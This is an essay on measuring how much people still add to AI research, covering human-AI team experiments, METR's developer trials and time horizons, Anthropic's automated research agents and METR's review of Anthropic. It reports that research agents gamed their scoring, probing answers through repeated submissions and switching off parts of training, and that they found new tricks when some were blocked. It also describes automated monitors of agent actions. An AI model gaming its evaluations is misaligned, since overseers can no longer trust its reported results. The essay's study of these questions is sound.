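Some code changes no longer get a human reviewer. At one company, the share of changes with at least one human reviewer fell from 89% to 68% as AI review spread, according to IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of changes proposed by agents had no record of human review.

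Someone who approves code without understanding it delays the work and probably catches few errors, so their contribution might already be negative by the removal test. They can still take the blame when the code fails, even though they can't explain why it failed.

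## Experiments comparing people, AI and both together

Researchers who study code review know how many bugs people catch and how many AI catches, but seldom how many the two catch together. An experiment to measure what people add to research needs three groups with the same task and budget: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. If their results are H, A and B, the marginal human contribution is B − A. Other pairs answer other questions, such as B − H for what AI adds to people's work.

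| Question | Results to compare |
|---|---|
| Can AI make any progress alone (adequacy)? | A with zero |
| How much does AI speed people up (uplift)? | B with H |
| Would losing the AI hurt more than losing the people (parity)? | A with H |
| What do people add, and would AI do better without them (supremacy)? | B with A |

The test for parity depends only on the performance of AI alone (A) and people alone (H), not on that of both together (B). Removing the AI lowers performance by B − H and removing the people lowers it by B − A, so losing the AI does more harm whenever A is greater than H. If agents beat researchers who work without AI, that is evidence of parity on the task, but people might still improve the agents' work a great deal. Most of the well-known experiments leave out one of the three groups.

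### Teams in which AI is the stronger partner

The largest collection of experiments with all three groups is now quite old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put results from different tasks on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

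g = (team's average score − average score of the better partner alone) / standard deviation.

On average, teams of people and AI did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a margin of error from −0.39 to −0.07), but clearly better than people without AI (g = 0.64).

Teams of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

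In one experiment, adding people to the AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%, which was 4 points lower than the AI alone. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%, which was 17 points higher than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at noticing when it is wrong. The same problem arises when people overrule a chess engine. When there are only two possible answers, a person has to be right in more than half of their overrides to help. If people overruled the AI on 20 out of 100 hotel reviews, a loss of 4 percentage points would mean that they were right 8 times and wrong 12 times. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made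 no significant difference.

Once AI is the stronger partner, giving a person the final say on everything will probably make results worse on average. But in 2014, chess teams of humans and engines outscored unaided engines that were far stronger than any human player. Comparing a team with whichever partner scored higher alone also makes the team look slightly worse than it is, because that partner had probably been a little lucky.

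The finding is harder to apply to research, because about 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the teams did slightly better than the stronger partner (g = 0.19), but this average comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. Those teams also did better on average than the stronger partner, but the margin of error is too wide to conclude much.

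AI companies mostly have people choose research directions and agents run the experiments. An AI that is better at research overall may still be worse than people at some parts of it, and people can help if they keep to those parts. But those parts will change with each new model, and the hotel review results suggest that people may not notice when the AI has become better than they are.

### Developers with and without AI

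Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually did better with AI than alone. In 2025, METR found a case where they didn't. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had sped them up.

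The AI tools dated from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown finding is out of date. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because many estimates of uplift come from asking staff how much faster they work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both margins of error included no effect. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole trial and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

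METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

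Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take 4 hours each without AI and 3.8 hours with it, and three that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. If the developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving will be 5%. Across all ten, AI reduces the work from 88 hours to about 33, a saving of 63%.

The way the developers worked also made the trial's results less reliable. Some ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they could not say how long either had taken. Some said that the quality of their work, such as how much documentation or testing it included, depended on whether they could use AI, so the finished tasks were not always comparable. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI.

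METR is considering trials with fixed tasks, shorter and better-paid sessions, and a design in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or none. All of these still need people willing to work without AI. An experiment measuring what people add would not need them, because it compares AI alone, which requires no volunteers, with people and AI together. As AI improves, uplift may become harder to measure than the human contribution.

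### Nine agents and two researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on the open problem of how well a strong AI model can learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are.

The weak model labelled examples, such as which of two chatbot replies was better, and the strong model had to learn the task without seeing any correct labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

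(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result).

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A score of 0.23 then means 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent thought up ideas, ran its own experiments and shared its code and findings with the others.

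The agents had far more working time than the researchers. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, so the two budgets may have been similar, not counting the researchers' computing. But the researchers only tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked and see their score each time, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

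The agents also cheated. On a binary question, an agent could change one answer, resubmit, and learn from the new score which answer was correct. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. In a coding version of the task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they did not need the weak model's labels. The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

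The methods worked only partly outside the original setting. The agents had developed them on chatbot replies, and Wen and colleagues tested two of them on mathematics and coding. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried a high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how likely the weak model is to be wrong about each example, combines that with the strong model's prediction, and trains on the corrected labels. The improvement was half a point, which could have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the strong model's predictions too crudely, so a better attempt might succeed.

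People had chosen the problem, the models and the score, built the data sets, and supplied working versions of the older methods. They also gave each agent a different, rather vague starting direction. Anthropic describes setting these directions as people's only meaningful role once the problem and the score were chosen.

Wen and colleagues tested part of that role by running another nine agents without assigned directions. These agents soon converged on a few approaches, progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score. This is close to a test of removing one human contribution, and the contribution did help. But the benefit may have come from making the agents try different things, in which case a program that assigned directions at random might have done as well. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, though that differs from having it write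 nine vague directions.

Prescribing how the agents should work also made them do worse. In early runs, Wen and colleagues gave the agents a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to analysing the results. The agents did better without prescribed steps, because they could run a small experiment first and drop an idea that failed. The researchers did not confirm this at full scale.

### Easy and hard starting points

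Agents have improved most quickly at speeding up existing code. In Anthropic's code-speed test, the speedup they achieved rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year, far surpassing skilled people, but the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Agents gain much less when people have already done most of the optimising. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time in 82 steps from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. In July, METR (2026) had agents try to speed up a version from March 2026 that took about 86 seconds. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise.

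METR looked for the budget above which people become better value than an agent, which it called the agent's "expenditure horizon". From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that people need about 16 hours, costing roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. The best agent was therefore better value than people on a small budget, but after $10,000 it had gained about 1.5%, while people would have gained about 4% for the same money.

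Whether AI has reached parity on a task can therefore depend on how much anyone is willing to spend. METR explains the pattern by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, then finds few more however long it continues. People pick more slowly but can reach a different and larger set.

METR did not test people and AI working together, but its model implies limits on how much they would gain. Suppose a laboratory has $10,000, lets the best agent make the cheap improvements and pays people to do the rest. It would gain at least the 4% that people gain alone. The agent can't save the laboratory more than its horizon of $3,300, so the laboratory could gain at most what people would achieve with $13,300, or about 5.3%. The agent alone would gain 1.5%, so removing people would eliminate between 62% and 72% of the progress, while removing the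 AI would eliminate at most 25%.

These percentages depend on a very uncertain estimate of what human work costs. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because human costs are almost all labour, while experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. People who used AI throughout, instead of taking over when it got stuck, might do better than 5.3%. The models tested are out of date, and METR has not published the same test with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

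The agents' ideas were usable but mostly unoriginal. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of them could go into the project. He described most as adjustments to existing settings, though he called one low-level change by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one". Some agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, also lets an agent repeatedly edit and test training code without a person. METR (2026) mentions that it sped up nanochat, Karpathy's small language-model project, but treats this as an anecdote. People tend to publish such runs when they succeed, and seldom record how long a person would have needed to find the same improvements. The runs are good evidence that agents can make some progress alone, which is all that adequacy requires, at least when a person has first supplied working code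 and a score.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon is the most widely used comparison between people and AI on the same tasks. METR pays skilled programmers to do a task and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same task and fits a curve to their success rates, which has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k].

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, it should complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour ones. The horizon measures difficulty by the time people need, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

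Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Time horizons used to double about every seven months, but lately they have doubled about every four.

The recent figures are very rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks. For its January release of the task set, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

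The same multiple in task length can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. A simple extrapolation from the early years could be too high or too low.

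The removal test depends more on which tasks the AI fails than on how many. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and sometimes completed the rest. If a research project included one necessary task that the model never completes, the project would still need people, even if AI could do everything else. A longer horizon doesn't show that such tasks have disappeared.

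Cost is unlikely to keep people involved in tasks of this kind. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. But METR's programmers were new to each task, and someone who already knows a project would often be faster.

The tasks are also tidier than most research. METR's original paper, as quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, lists several differences from real work: a program can score every task, nobody has to deal with other people or agents, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. On real research tasks inside OpenAI, agents working alone completed an estimated 35% of those lasting four to eight hours in October 2026, according to the company's *Research acceleration*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such company data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what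 AI can do in practice. The gap between benchmark and company results may partly reflect how companies define a task and when they count it as done, but lower success on real work fits METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Tests of research skills have also become too easy for models. CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, went from about 20% in 2024 to nearly solved fifteen months later. METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some abilities is still exponential, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. They did worse than people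 at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

### The work that comes before the test

| Experiment | Groups | What people chose in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues' collection | All three | Tasks, answers to choose from, scoring |
| METR's developer trials | People alone, both | Tasks, which the developers picked themselves |
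| Anthropic's alignment agents | People alone, AI alone | Problem, data, score, starting directions |
| NanoGPT speedrun | People alone (estimated), AI alone | Goal, rules, starting code |
| Anthropic's code-speed test | People alone, AI alone | Goal, correctness checks, starting code |
| METR's time horizon | People alone, AI alone | Tasks, scoring |

In every experiment with an "AI alone" group, people had first turned part of a problem into a task with a score. The results don't measure how much that preparation contributed. The contribution may be small, since thousands of agents can use a good scoring method for months. It may also be most of the intellectual work, as finding a question that an experiment can answer often is in science.

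Wen and colleagues concluded from their experiment that the bottleneck in such research is moving from having ideas to designing the evaluations that agents work towards. This makes METR's November result more important than it looks, because the models failed outright at designing a test, which people did before the other experiments began. However, METR's staff judged how useful the models' work was to them, and a model might design a test that is good enough for other agents to make progress with.

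Whether AI appears to have overtaken researchers can also depend on the code it starts with, so an experimenter could get either result by choosing that code. Agents made Anthropic's unoptimised code 52 times as fast, but made the NanoGPT code 1.5% faster. The models and measures differed, but most of the contrast probably comes from how much room for improvement people had left.

### What a real removal experiment would need

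A real removal experiment would give the same broad goal, such as making a language model of a certain size more capable, to teams of researchers with agents and to teams of agents alone. All the teams would start with the same code, models and computing power, and would have to find their own questions and build their own tests. A third group of teams, made up of researchers without modern AI, would be needed only to measure uplift and parity.

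The agents should also get the money that the researchers would have cost. Ten people working 1,000 hours each at $150 an hour cost $1.5 million, which would buy 600,000 GPU hours at $2.50 each. Otherwise, the experiment would count the benefit of having people but not what they cost. The mixed teams should be free to decide how much to leave to the agents, because requiring people to approve everything could make them look like a burden when the requirement caused the problem.

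Outside evaluators would write the tests after the work had ended, so that agents could not fit their work to the tests, as agents did in Anthropic's experiment. The evaluators would score the finished models without knowing which team had made each one. All the teams would use a stored copy of the internet, so that agents could not pick up new ideas from researchers elsewhere. The experiment would have to last long enough for the agents to use up the ideas they started with, which probably means a year or more.

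The number of teams is the greatest obstacle. Suppose the progress of similar teams has a standard deviation of 30% of the average. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d, each set needs about

16 × (0.3/d)²

teams. Cotra's threshold for full automation, a slowdown of 25%, would take about 23 teams of each kind. Redwood Research's threshold of 5% would take 576. No number of teams could show that people add exactly nothing, only that they add less than some amount.

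A company is unlikely to pay for hundreds of research teams, but it could remove one human contribution at a time, as Wen and colleagues did when they took away the starting directions. The next step would be to compare directions written by researchers, written by AI and drawn at random. After that, agents could choose the score, and finally the problem. Runs like theirs cost about $18,000 each, so twenty of each kind would cost less than many companies spend on a single large training run. Such small experiments can't show what happens at full scale, where the transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 failed, but they could show which human contributions agents can already replace.

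## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies can measure how research is going with people and AI working together, though they won't dismiss their researchers as an experiment. Anthropic has published several such measurements, and in 2026 it let METR examine its internal data. The results range from a doubling in the pace of progress to staff who feel 12 times as productive, but none directly measures what AI would achieve alone.

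### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Economists often study automation with O\*NET, an American database of about 1,000 jobs and their tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, considers those tasks far too broad for following the automation of AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale of six automation levels that Epoch AI developed.

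| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People work without AI |
| AL1 and AL2 | AI helps, but less than at AL3 |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI does everything, with no person involved |

Suppose a training run keeps crashing. At AL3, a researcher tells Claude which records to read and which repairs to try. At AL4, the researcher asks Claude to find and fix the fault, then reviews the result. At AL5, Claude would notice the crashes, decide they were worth fixing, and test and install a repair without asking anyone.

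In September 2026 Anthropic used this scale for a prototype index of its own research. The company took the tasks from Slack messages and other work records, and its own models did most of the rating. According to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic*, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from the July records into 542 categories. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

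Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such an index and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. Even a small bias could inflate the index. If Claude really led 20% of tasks and the rating model wrongly counted 7.5% of the others as led by Claude, the index would show 26%. But the same bias would have pushed February's figure above the reported 7%, unless far fewer tasks came close to AL4 then. So overrating probably can't explain most of the rise, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

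The index can't show how much progress would continue without people, partly because every AL4 task has a supervisor and the index would not distinguish supervisors by how much they contribute. A supervisor who approves everything adds almost nothing, while one who stops a single mistaken project may save months of work.

Anthropic's monitoring figures show that people can't be checking most of what its agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of those reach a person. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, not poor research, so they don't show how often people correct Claude's scientific judgement. Most of that correction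 must happen when people give instructions or review results.

The share of tasks that Claude leads is also weak evidence of how often it leads whole projects. If a project needs ten tasks and Claude leads each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would lead all ten only 35% of the time. At 26% per task, it would lead all ten about once in 700,000 projects. In practice, the tasks that Claude leads probably cluster in certain kinds of project, which would make projects led entirely by Claude much more common than that. The index could also understate what AI can do, because a researcher may closely direct work that Claude could have led.

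### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held around 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

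METR saw a great deal of data that companies normally keep secret. According to METR's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, improvements in algorithms, staff numbers, surveys, and the amount of code that people and teams produced. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

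The public saw much less than METR did. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

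METR's data included both records of which staff members were credited with progress and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. These would probably be better evidence of who is needed for progress than any benchmark score, but METR could describe the data only in summary.

### Has the pace really doubled?

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the project's staff held this view, though they disagreed among themselves. Before the project, they thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as it advances and depends on growth in computing power.

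The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval doesn't cover every uncertainty in the method. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

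A single large improvement could also look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose models usually gain 10 points a year, and then one unusually good model adds an extra 10. That year's gain would be 20, but the next year's could be 10 again. According to thezvi, Anthropic's public models alone were compatible with something like this, with a jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend.

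The Indian Express reports that three of those models finished training between July and October. They are also the reason METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anyone who followed only the products on sale would have seen the acceleration late.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful models were becoming in practice.

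### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. In interviews and surveys, staff also described large benefits from AI. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Ruling out training compute still leaves several explanations besides AI. Researchers may have had better ideas, or projects started years earlier may have begun to produce results. METR had evidence about such causes that it could not publish, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at 80%.

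If the estimate is right, Anthropic's pace without AI would be roughly 62% of its current pace. With the earlier pace set at 1, the current pace is 1.9, an acceleration of 0.9. AI contributes 80% of that acceleration, or 0.72, so the pace without AI would be 1.18.

| Current pace | Pace without AI's share of the acceleration | Loss from removing that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 38% |
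| 3 | 1.4 | 53% |

The real losses would probably be somewhat larger, because Anthropic's staff already used AI during the earlier period, so a pace of 1 includes some help from it. On the middle row, AI research at Anthropic would reach parity if AI alone could sustain more than about 62% of the present pace. METR's estimates don't show how much of the pace AI alone could sustain, and we can't calculate it from the acceleration, whatever percentages we choose.

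Anthropic staff told METR that research was faster mainly because AI assisted people, rather than because it made contributions on its own. There were signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. But according to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

That is the assessment's most relevant finding for the removal test, though it is a judgement, not a measurement. If a few major contributions produce most of the progress, removing the people who make them would slow the company drastically. But AI could still make many small improvements without people, and Anthropic's distance from parity depends on how much progress those improvements would add up to.

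METR also considered limits on algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version.

The limits in that finding don't include human judgement. With plentiful data and computing power, progress could continue even if every project still had to wait for a person to choose its direction. AI would also have room to become more useful, so plentiful data and computing power are better evidence that the acceleration can continue than that it can continue without people.

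### Anthropic's reply and its August report

McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised another report in the coming weeks, with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands under its safety policy.

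Anthropic had already published an estimate that METR considered too low. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2.

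METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public wording was accurate for that indicator, since 1.97 is below 2, but it was misleading because readers could reasonably take it to mean a much lower figure.

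METR agreed in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra went further after reading the November assessment, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi).

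### Why 12 times the productivity gives twice the progress

| Measure at Anthropic | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | More than 80% in May 2026 | Who writes the code |
| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | How much code the company adds |
| Work led by Claude | 26% in August 2026 | How closely people direct tasks |
| Staff self-reports | About 12 times in October 2026 | How productive people feel compared with having no AI |
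| Progress in model capabilities | About 2 times the earlier pace in October 2026 | How fast benchmark scores rise |

Claude's share of the code can't exceed 100%, however much code is written. If engineers wrote as much code themselves as before and Claude brought the total to eight times the old level, Claude's share would be 87.5%. If the total then rose to 100 times the old level, its share would be 99%. A small rise in the share can therefore accompany a very large rise in the total, or no rise if people write less code themselves.

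The amount of code overstates progress too. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa similarly converts the same figure into an uplift of about 2.5. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to produce useless code.

Another Anthropic figure is more relevant to whether people are needed. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. People can spend less time writing instructions for an agent that can handle vague requests. But somebody still made the requests, and the figure covers only the coding part of research.

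Staff can honestly report a twelvefold gain even if research is only twice as fast, because the question has more than one reasonable answer. A hypothetical researcher works eight hours a day. She used to spend four hours coding and four reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. AI now makes her coding 20 times as fast but doesn't help with the rest, and she still spends four hours on each.

Without AI, the work she does today would take 84 hours (80 of coding and four of other work), so she could say that AI makes her 10.5 times as productive. With AI, the work she used to do in a day would take 12 minutes of coding and four hours of other work. On that comparison, she is only 1.9 times as productive.

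The better estimate depends on how valuable the extra code is. 10.5 may be close if she spends the time on experiments she always wanted to run, but 1.9 is nearer if she mostly writes tools she would never have missed. Someone answering a quick poll is likely to think of today's work, which gives the larger number.

The twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company. Everyone may finish their own work sooner and then wait for the same computers, reviewers or decisions. People also misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they thought AI had made them faster.

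Timing also explains some of the difference. Staff had reported about half as much uplift a few months earlier, when they used Claude Mythos 5. A model that finished training in September or October could hardly have helped build the models METR had scores for. If the newest model is as useful as staff report, the benefit should appear in later models.

METR had criticised Anthropic's use of surveys before, in a May review of the automated research section of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). That section relied partly on a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. A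 survey about whether AI can replace a researcher could fail to measure that acceleration at all.

Greenblatt doubted an earlier estimate that Claude Mythos made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Anthropic had said that it took the figure seriously and that it matched the company's own experience. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt proposed a stricter reading of such a claim, under which a fourfold uplift means Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could all work four hours in every hour without getting tired.

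The extra speed in this comparison applies to everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI helped that much. He wrote that if he came to believe it did, he would expect much more powerful AI much sooner.

METR's later estimates can be used to test his doubt. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it raises the pace from 1.18 to 1.9, or by a factor of 1.6. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb that progress is proportional to labour^0.55, with the same computing power, that would require an uplift of

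1.6^(1/0.55) ≈ 2.4.

A fourfold uplift would have made progress about 2.1 times as fast. This calculation supports Greenblatt's doubt, although METR was studying newer models than the one he wrote about. But it relies on an uncertain exponent. Cotra inferred an uplift of about 10 from the same doubled pace, which implies that extra labour helps much less than the calculation assumes. Greenblatt also underestimated the pace. He had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, as thezvi notes.

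Overall progress is the best of these measures for judging how much AI helps, because it counts results instead of activity. But like uplift, it is almost no use for judging how much people help.

A company could measure what human supervision adds by leaving a random sample of its AI-led tasks unsupervised. Outside reviewers would then compare the results with those of supervised tasks, without knowing which were which. This would test only one part of the human contribution, since people would still have chosen the tasks.

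### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models and an early example of AI improving its own training. AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. The calculation must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, which limited how much speeding it up could shorten the whole run, as Amdahl's law describes. People had chosen the calculation and supplied an automatic way to score each attempt.

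OpenAI has published figures that suggest a different cause of recent progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how the company tracks pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The company uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Lower numbers are better. On OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics.

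If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the newer model about 47%. Pachocki argues that small gains in prediction like this one have repeatedly brought abilities that nobody had foreseen.

The measure improved much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration. Both claims can be true because they concern different companies and different measures, and perplexity leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Still, OpenAI's explanation shows that a company's progress can speed up sharply without AI assistance being the main cause, which is a reason for caution about METR's 80% figure.

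Pachocki also thinks the usual measures of automation miss the importance of individual ideas. AI might come up with a few simple ideas for pretraining that people have overlooked for years. In an index of tasks, such an idea could count as one task out of thousands, though it might matter more than all the others. He says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and that a wave of such advances is conceivable as early as 2027.

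OpenAI's agents had a 35% success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours. This measurement is closer to the removal test than Anthropic's 26% because no person helps during the task, though people still chose the tasks.

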